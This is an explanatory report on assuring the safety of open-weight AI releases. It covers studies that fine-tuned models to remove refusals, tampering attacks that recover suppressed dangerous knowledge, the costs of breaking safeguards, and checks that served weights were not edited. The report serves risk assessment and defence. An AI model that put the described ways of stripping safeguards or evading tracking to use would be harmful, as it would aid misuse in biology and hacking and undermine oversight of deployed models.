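OpenAI researchers ran this study in 2025 to estimate what a well-funded attacker could achieve. They removed the model's refusals and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using the same system that trains OpenAI's reasoning models. For biology, they trained it to answer questions with a web browser. The training data combined public question sets, unpublished company data and exercises generated with another OpenAI model. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges,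 in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text.

They compared the results with o3, one of OpenAI's most capable closed models at the time. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with web browsing.

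After the hacking practice, scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. Removing refusals could not help because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Other ways of raising the scores added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

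OpenAI calls its threshold for concern High. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the maliciously trained model did not reach High in biology or hacking.

A real attacker might still do better. Wallace and colleagues list several changes that could have raised the scores, including more varied training data, better software tools around the model, and further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. But few attackers could match the company's unpublished data and training system, so the study probably overestimates what most of them could do soon after release.

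Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran a similar study in 2026 on its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested their knowledge of weapons and hacking. These versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release and found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase the risk. The post gives no scores. It also describes training only for compliance, whereas Wallace and colleagues also trained for skill, so it provides less evidence about what an expert attacker could do.

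Developers of open-weight language models rarely report tampering tests. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of these models and found such tests reported only for gpt-oss. The other developers may have run tests without reporting them.

### Tampering as a way to measure capability

Tampering can also reveal abilities a model has but does not show. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of dangerous biology. They saved each model at several stages of training and added one published by other researchers, for a total of 65. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the weights or internal activations. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP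 biology test, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator using only prompts would have concluded that the circuit-breaking model had almost no knowledge of the subject. Tampering revealed that it had more, and the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 updates and 128 examples. TAR resisted tampering best, but the text that model produced was often not fluent.

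These results also matter for hosted models, whose users can change only the prompt. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. On 60 of them, fine-tuning also did at least as well as a prompt attack that the UK's AI Security Institute had kept private. A company could therefore fine-tune its own model to get a cautious estimate of what users might extract with prompts nobody has thought of yet. Che and colleagues compare this to designing a building to withstand several times its expected load. All their models were derived from one original model, so the pattern may not hold for others.

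For an open-weight model, this margin disappears because the attacker can fine-tune too. Let C be the highest score that any attacker within a given budget could get from the weights. A tester who tries some of the possible attacks and records the best score, c, knows only that

c ≤ C.

A failed attack leaves c unchanged and doesn't show how much higher C might be. After five prompt attacks, c for the circuit-breaking model was 28%, although C was at least 66%. Attacks put an upper limit on a breaking budget, because it is a minimum over all attacks, and a lower limit on capability after tampering, because it is a maximum. Tampering tests usually give higher estimates of that capability than prompts do, but a stronger attack can exceed any of them. They therefore don't provide "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the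 Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, says they do.

### Comparing a release with what is already available

A developer can also argue that the release adds little to what attackers already have. The added risk, often called marginal risk, is how much more harm people could do with the new model than without it.

Wallace and colleagues compared their maliciously trained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which they did not train further. Those models would probably have scored higher after similar training, so the comparison tends to overstate how much gpt-oss added to what existing open-weight models could do. Even so, the researchers called the addition small. They found that another open-weight model already matched or came close to the released gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

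Test scores measure added risk only indirectly. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that people increasingly cite such trials in decisions about release, but describes the methods for evaluating misuse as immature.

The result of a comparison between open-weight and closed models depends on its date. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that on December 3, 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, measured by how long open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models have already achieved. If Moonshot had published the same weights six months earlier, they would have been ahead of every public closed model on that measure, and the claim that they added little would have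 been much harder to defend.

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the tests. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private benchmarks may be fairer. A developer who wants to show that a release adds little could choose the measure that best supports that claim.

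A comparison with closed models also assumes that attackers can use those models freely. Providers of closed models can monitor users, refuse requests and close accounts, and an open-weight model removes these obstacles. If the baseline includes only models that people can download, a release that trails the closed models by three months may still be a large advance. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, another open-weight model, 177 days behind the best closed models, so K3.1 Pro was 84 days ahead of Ergo. Developers therefore need to state which baseline they use and why it is realistic for the attackers they consider.

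### When small additions accumulate

Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 100, the best open-weight model scores 60, and every developer considers a 4-point increase small. If each new release scores 4 points higher than the one before, the tenth reaches 100. No developer has broken the rule, because the rule compares each release only with its predecessor.

Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend judging a release's absolute risk as well as its added risk. OpenAI did both for gpt-oss by asking whether the model reached High capability and whether it advanced the capabilities of open-weight models. An absolute limit stops the series in the example at whatever level the developers choose, but only if they all respect it. If one releases a model above the limit, the others can again argue that their own models add little.

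A new model may also look safe by comparison only because existing models are already dangerous. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. A second model with the same ability would show no added risk in that comparison, though it might be cheaper or easier to use. Thinking Machines says it considered both how capable Inkling was and whether its accessibility and ease of customisation could make harmful abilities easier to use.

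Releases also help developers build later models. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A comparison made on the day of release leaves out this contribution.

### A short safety case

A safety case is a structured argument from evidence to a claim with stated limits. Che and colleagues suggest using tampering tests in safety cases, because tests that only change the prompt can miss serious failures. The following example uses an imaginary open-weight release and invented numbers. The claim is that, on the release date, the model gives little additional help with one kind of attack and stays below a danger threshold. The claim covers groups that can spend up to $5 million but cannot train an equivalent model.

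| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Somebody will remove the model's refusals. | Assumed |
| 2. The strongest modified version that the developer could produce scored 61 on the chosen test. | Tested |
| 3. No group covered by the claim will get a score above 65 from the model. | Assumed |
| 4. An existing open-weight model scored 58 after the same kind of training. | Tested |
| 5. The release raises the best score available to these groups by at most 7 points. | Proved from steps 3 and 4 |
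| 6. An increase of 7 points gives little additional help in practice. | Assumed |
| 7. A model that scores 65 is below the level at which it would give a novice serious help. | Assumed |

The assumption in step 1 is safe because, if it is wrong, the release is less dangerous. Step 4 needs only a lower limit on what attackers can already do, and a successful test provides one. The proof in step 5 subtracts one number from another, so it is only as reliable as those two numbers.

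Step 3 is the weakest because it needs an upper limit, and the test in step 2 gives only a lower one. The 4-point allowance is a judgement, which a developer can support by showing that twice as much training barely raised the score, or that outside experts who tried other methods did no better. If the experts' best score was 64, the developer should increase the allowance. A certificate for small weight changes would not help, since an attacker can make larger ones.

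Uplift trials could test part of steps 6 and 7. For example, a trial might show that novices with a model scoring 65 complete barely more of a harmless practice task than novices with a search engine. The developer would still have to assume that the practice task resembles a real attack.

If new evidence contradicts step 3 for a hosted model, the developer can withdraw the model. For an open-weight model, step 3 has to hold for as long as people use copies of it, even if they use training methods invented after its release. The gap in step 5 may shrink as other developers publish better models, but that would not make step 7 true. Developers can therefore apply what they learn from a failed safety case mainly when deciding about the next release.

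### Releasing in stages

A staged release lets the developer gather some of this evidence while it can still withhold the weights. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that starts with hosted access for a limited group, then opens monitored access to the public, and may end with open weights. Early users can include security specialists, who repair weaknesses before attackers get the model, and safety researchers with white-box access.

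The company also runs Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune models without receiving the weights. Customers get many of the benefits of an open-weight model, and the company can still monitor them and revoke their access. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives GLM-5.3 as another example. Its developer, Z.AI, first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

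The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of green models, restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and suspend the release of red ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety. These categories help only if developers decide in advance what evidence puts a model in each. Thinking Machines says it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage.

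A staged release provides assurance only if a bad result at one stage can prevent the next. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot offered the model through its hosted service on October 23 and promised to publish the weights by November 4. Twelve days is enough to notice obvious problems, but a promised date makes it awkward to act on them. Attackers who know that the weights are coming may also wait until they are published, when nobody will be monitoring them. Low misuse during the hosted stage is therefore weak evidence about misuse after publication.

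Casper and colleagues discuss two ways to release part of a model's workings while keeping control of the rest. In a split deployment, some layers run on the user's device and others on the developer's server. The device and server have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and users may be able to reconstruct or imitate the withheld layers. Researchers do not yet know how the model's size or the number of withheld layers affects the difficulty of doing this. The other option is to publish an encrypted model that accepts only inputs encrypted by the developer. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while leading models have many billions. Casper and colleagues treat both options as possible stages before an open release, because users cannot run the full model on their own.

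### Tracking modified copies

After release, a developer can try to track how people change the model and where copies go. Casper and colleagues describe two main methods, both of which help identify a model but don't show whether it is safe. One is watermarking. Watermarks that depend on a special way of choosing words are easy to switch off, so durable ones have to be in the weights. Even these can become undetectable after the model is fine-tuned, merged, pruned or stored at lower precision.

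Heritage inference compares the weights of two models to work out whether one descends from the other. A single comparison takes little computation, but mapping every model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, would take millions of comparisons, and users may upload thousands of new models a day. Most methods also assume that each model has one parent, so they cannot handle models made by merging several others. Distilled models are also hard to trace, because they may have a different architecture from the model they imitate. Somebody who wants to hide a model's origin can exploit these weaknesses.

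Cryptography could also let a developer prove how it trained a model, for instance that it left out a certain kind of data. This would help people further down the supply chain trust the original release, but Casper and colleagues say that such a proof currently takes far too much computation for a model with billions of weights and trillions of pieces of training data.

Tracking can still help when people share copies openly. A hosting site can remove a harmful version so that casual users have more trouble finding it, and researchers can measure how soon such versions appear and how often people download them. A developer could use those figures to correct the assumptions in its next safety case. But these methods cannot find a copy that stays on a private computer. The framework suggests watching for indirect signs, such as abuse of similar hosted models, but acknowledges that this does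 not fully solve the problem.

### Is it worth raising the attacker's costs?

Casper and colleagues argue that practical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning onerous enough. They expect combinations of imperfect safeguards to reduce harm substantially, but say it is unclear whether tamper resistance can ever create a meaningful barrier. The case for tamper resistance is strongest against amateurs, who may give up if an attack needs special skills. According to the framework, running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers.

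The counterargument is that AI agents can increasingly supply the expertise needed to remove a safeguard. Removing one is a small engineering project, and AI companies are trying to build agents that can do machine-learning engineering by themselves. Agents can also help with the data. Wallace and colleagues used another model to produce some of their biology exercises, although they thought assembling parts of their data still required more expertise than a novice has.

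Agents change the cost calculation for an attack. Suppose an attack needs $20,000 of an engineer's time and $500 of computing, and a defence multiplies the computing cost by ten.

| Who does the engineering | Cost without the defence | Cost with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| A hired engineer | $20,500 | $25,000 |
| An agent that costs $100 | $600 | $5,100 |

An attacker who uses an agent instead of hiring an engineer pays only about a fifth as much to break the defended model. A defence that relies on the attacker's lack of skill would lose nearly all its value. But the defence in the table multiplies the attacker's total cost by 8.5 with an agent, compared with 1.2 with an engineer. Agents therefore strengthen the case for defences that force attackers to use more computing power or obtain scarce data, provided that the agents cannot find a cheaper way around them.

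The cost of computing is also likely to fall. Suppose a developer wants an attack to cost at least $10,000 three years after release. If computing costs fall by a factor of 1.4 each year, the attack must cost about $27,000 at release. If better training methods raise that factor to 4.2, the figure is about $740,000. The long attack on the comparatively small *Deep Ignorance* models cost about $136.

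Making a defence expensive to break may not deter the most dangerous attackers. A group that can pay for a laboratory to make a biological weapon can probably afford another $10,000 for computing. A high cost also doesn't stop attackers from sharing a tampered copy or switching to another open-weight model.

Making a model's safeguards harder to remove is most useful when no comparable unprotected model exists and society can use the delay, for example to repair vulnerable software. A developer who relies on this delay should state how long it will last and which attackers it will affect.

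Assurance also depends on which agents attackers can use. The provider of a hosted agent can refuse to help remove a safeguard and can close the user's account, but nobody has that control over an agent that runs on open weights. If open-weight agents trail closed ones in engineering by about three months, as Raschka estimated for general ability, they will be able to break a defence that only the best closed agents can break now within a few months.

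## Can a deployer prove that the weights were not changed?

Anyone can edit published weights, but many people use a model that somebody else runs. A hospital that pays for a hosted model needs to know that its answers come from the same weights that the developer tested, but it doesn't need those weights to withstand edits.

A check that the weights were not changed can rely on a hash of the model file, hardware that reports what it is running, or a mathematical proof about each answer. If the check succeeds, the only member of the edit set is no change, so tests of the unchanged model apply, though they still cover only a sample of prompts.

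### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and for the functions in common use, nobody knows how to find two files with the same string. *Sentry*, a 2025 paper on authenticating machine-learning files, explains how the signing framework Sigstore uses this. A developer hashes the file and signs the result, and anyone who receives the file can hash it again and check the signature.

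The check proves to whoever holds the file that it is identical to the one the developer signed. The proof holds if the hash function is secure, the developer has kept the signing key secret, and the recipient knows which key to trust. The check takes one pass through the file and adds no time to each answer. If hashing ran at 2 gigabytes a second, a model with 32 billion 16-bit weights would take 32 seconds to check.

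Many people run a quantized copy instead of the signed file, usually one made by a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of quantized models in the common GGUF format, of which 198 contained weights. None fully recorded the software environment that produced the copy, so nobody could rebuild any of these files exactly from the published records alone. The third party could sign its copy, but the signature would prove only who made it, not that it came from the developer's weights.

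Better records would solve much of this problem. Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings for four repositories and reproduced seven of the eight files bit for bit on one type of processor. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on all the platforms they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%. Exact reproduction matters because a checker who allows for rounding differences can miss tampering. Liu and Tsai's statistical tests completely failed to detect one targeted edit.

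The signature also has to cover the templates and settings files that surround the model, which developers often leave unsigned. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these files. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack.

### Changes in memory

Suppose an operator checks the model file's hash at 9:00 and loads the weights into memory at 9:01. At 9:05, malicious software edits the copy in memory. The hash still matches at 10:00 because the file on disk has not changed, but every answer since 9:05 has come from an edited model. The software could also leave the weights alone and alter the internal activations during each computation, which no hash of the weights would reveal. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current checks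 cover the model file but not everything else that runs with it.

An honest operator could hash the weights in memory every few minutes, and certificates for small faults might cover a few bits flipped between hashes. This does not help a customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator also controls the program that computes the hash and could hash an intact copy while using an edited one to answer.

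### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer designed to keep out even the machine's operator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a version that combines Intel processors with Nvidia GPUs. The hardware encrypts the memory, detects tampering with it, and signs a report, called an attestation, on the software loaded at launch. A remote customer can verify the signature because it traces back to the manufacturer.

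The operator can connect the report to particular weights by publishing a program that hashes the weights as it loads them and stops if the hash is wrong. The customer checks that the report identifies this program and that the program contains the hash of the tested model. The report also has to be recent and tied to the customer's connection. Otherwise, the operator could present a genuine report from one machine and answer the customer from another.

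This convinces anyone who trusts the manufacturer, the firmware and the published program. It also prevents the 9:05 edit, because malicious software outside the protected area cannot write to memory inside it. But the report describes the software at launch, so it would not reveal an attacker who later exploited a flaw in the program.

The protection slows language models only slightly when operators configure it well. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a 4–8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100. The loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured a loss of about 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. They measured a loss of 10–13% when training on eight GPUs.

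The large losses came mainly from communication. Each command sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In a test program that sent about 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long, but only 4% longer when the program bundled the commands. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and measured only how protection affected performance.

That security has failed before. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected areas by observing side effects such as timing, exploiting firmware flaws, and attaching equipment to a server's memory. An attacker with an attestation key can sign convincing reports that a server is running software it isn't. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's stated protection for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks.

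This exclusion matters most when the operator is the suspect, because the operator has physical access to the machine. Attestation gives stronger evidence that the weights are unchanged when the suspect is a remote intruder, or when a separate company guards the data centre.

### Checking a computation without repeating it

A proof of inference shows that a particular set of weights produced an answer, without requiring the checker to trust the operator or special hardware. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short value that, like a hash, ties the operator to one set of weights. The operator then attaches a proof to each answer. These proofs are practical to check because checking can take far less work than repeating the computation.

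Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and a checker can test a reported matrix product without recomputing it. Suppose a server multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the server reports 51 instead of 50. The checker picks two random numbers, say 3 and 10, and multiplies the second matrix by them to get (75, 101). It then multiplies the first matrix by this result to get (277, 629). Multiplying the reported product by the same random numbers gives (277, 639), which doesn't match, so the reported product is wrong.

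The check misses this error only if the second random number is zero. If the checker draws from 2 billion values, the chance of missing it is 1 in 2 billion. For two matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. Modern proof systems combine random checks like this one with commitments, so the checker never needs to see the full matrices.

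Producing the proof is still slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that another system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce a complete proof of the same model's inference.

Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and Anthropic's researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, tested the other system, also called Sable, on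 three Qwen models. The table gives Sable's results for Qwen2.5-32B, except for the range of computing costs, which covers all three models.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | 32 billion weights |
| Proving cost, compared with running the model | about 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
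| Time to check | about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |
| What a proof checks | One token by default | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |

The overhead ratios use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. FlashProve's figures, apart from the last row, come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. She also describes FlashProve's machine-checked proofs, which cover the protocol and a slow reference program for checking answers. Anthropic does not promise that the faster programs match the protocol exactly.

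### From a published hash to a checked answer

With Sable, a customer can check an answer from an open-weight model as follows:

1. The developer publishes the weights, a program that converts them to integers, and two hashes. One fixes the converted weights and the other fixes the remaining constants. Anyone can recompute both.
2. The customer sends a prompt and a fresh random number.
3. The server hashes that number together with the weight hash, the prompt and the sampling settings. The result is a seed that determines every random choice in the reply.
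4. The server runs the integer model and uses the seed to choose each token. Suppose three possible tokens have scores of 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024, which add up to 7,168, and the seed gives the fraction 0.7. The server multiplies the two and rounds down to 5,017. The second token covers the range from 4,096 to 6,143, so the server must choose it.
5. The server sends the reply and a proof. For 4,096 tokens, producing the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs about 6.4 cents.
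6. The customer compares the hashes in the proof with the published ones, makes sure that the server has not added a hidden instruction to the prompt, and runs the checking program.

If the server had used pruned weights and obtained a different reply, it would be extremely unlikely to produce a valid proof for the published hash. Solberg puts the chance of this at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about 1 in 10³¹, for a single attempt at the interactive version of the proof, assuming an ideal hash function. The customer needs to get the published hashes from somewhere other than the server, because a dishonest server could supply the hashes of an edited model.

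The proof concerns the reply, not the contents of the server's memory. A server could answer with an edited model and, if the original model gives the same reply, run the original afterwards to produce the proof. The customer who receives that reply is not harmed, but nobody can tell from the proof whether the server's other replies came from the original.

Sable suits open-weight models because each proof reveals some numbers derived from the weights. A recipient could reconstruct all the weights after about 19,000 proofs. FlashProve hides the weights, so a company can use it for a closed model.

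### The proved model may not be the tested one

Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding can depend on the order of additions, which can vary with the software and hardware. FlashProve and Sable avoid this by proving the output of an integer version of the model. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most probable token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in a test text, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher.

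Converting the model is therefore itself an edit. If the developer ran its safety tests on the 16-bit model, even a perfect proof about the integer model does not make those results apply to it. The developer has to test the integer version and serve that same version to customers.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs for models in their usual floating-point form. The server records its computation, and the proof checks randomly chosen parts of it, allowing for rounding. This is meant to catch a provider that saves money by substituting a cheaper model. At the default settings, the guarantee still allows a provider to skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply.

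An edit that removes refusals can be much smaller. Suppose a provider alters one of 36 layers that each take the same amount of computation. The proof checks each part using the inputs the server actually gave it, so the later layers still count as correct and only about 3% of the computation is wrong. Random checks may catch the altered layer, but the guarantee does not cover it. Song also considers a threshold of 10%, which would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work and still would not cover this edit.

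### Proof of identity is not proof of safety

Suppose a hosted model gives 10 million replies a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful. The operator could attach a valid proof to every reply, including the 1,000 harmful ones. The proofs would establish which model produced each reply, and customers could use that evidence in a complaint, but the proofs would not prevent any harm.

A matching hash also cannot reveal a fault that was present from the start. Liu and Tsai discuss full-precision weights that an attacker has designed to misbehave after quantization. A checker who repeats the quantization gets exactly the published file, because whoever quantized the weights followed the procedure honestly.

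A different system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or sampling rule can change the model's answers without changing any weights. A useful check therefore covers the prompt and sampling rule as well as the weights, and the developer has to test the same combination that the deployer uses.

### Encrypted and locked weights

An operator can try to prevent edits as well as detect them, for example by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to trusted hardware that has passed attestation. A thief who copies the encrypted file cannot run or edit the model without the key. The hardware still has to decrypt the weights internally to use them, so this protection also depends on the hardware.

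Weight locking leaves the model usable by anyone but is meant to make it resist further training. *Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking* (Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou and colleagues, July 2026) tested this on Evo-1, a model trained on DNA sequences. Developers of such models often leave the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but these genomes are widely available, so an attacker can fine-tune the model on them. The researchers applied spectral deformation, the method behind SpecDef, and measured the model's ability on three tasks involving human viruses.

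Ordinary fine-tuning of all the locked model's weights made it worse than the original, which was not trained on viruses, at predicting how likely a virus is to cause disease and which hosts it infects. Low-rank adaptation did not improve it either. An informed attacker who restructured the layers recovered the ability to predict disease, but needed more computing power. This agrees with the earlier theorem that an attacker can undo such defences by enlarging the network.

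### Program obfuscation

Obfuscation aims to turn a program into a form that anyone can run but nobody can usefully reverse-engineer. Under the strongest definition, the code would reveal nothing that a user could not learn by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. Open weights obfuscated this way would reveal no more about a language model than a hosted service does. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can obfuscate every program this strongly.

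A simplified version of their argument uses a program with two long random passwords, a and b, and a secret. The program has two functions:

- It returns b if the user enters a, and otherwise returns nothing.
- It accepts another program as input, runs that program on a, and reveals the secret if the result is b.

Someone who can only submit inputs has practically no chance of guessing a password or writing a program that passes the test. But someone who has the code can give the program a copy of itself as input. The copy returns b when run on a, so the program outputs its secret. This works however thoroughly the code is scrambled, because a scrambled copy must still behave the same way.

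The proof does not show that language models in particular are impossible to obfuscate. It also does not rule out a weaker form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes it infeasible to tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and give the same output for every input. Cryptographers have constructions for this, but these are far too slow for a language model.

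Even a fast version would give a limited guarantee. Suppose a model that refuses harmful requests gave the same reply to every possible prompt as a model of the same size that had never learned anything dangerous. Scrambling would then make the first model as hard to exploit as the second. But real models give harmful answers to some prompts, so no harmless model matches them on every input. An attacker could also distil the scrambled model.

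### Weights on somebody else's machine

None of these checks constrains someone who has unencrypted weights on their own hardware. They can ignore the signature, run the model outside any protected area, and produce no proofs. If they edit the model, its hash will no longer match the original, but only people who check the hash will see this.

The checks can still influence companies that need permission or customers. Constantin reports Anthropic's suggestion that regulators could use proofs to confirm that a provider's chips are serving approved models. A regulator would also need to know which chips the provider has and account for the work they do. Otherwise, the provider could supply a proof for every answer from its approved model while running an edited copy on other machines.
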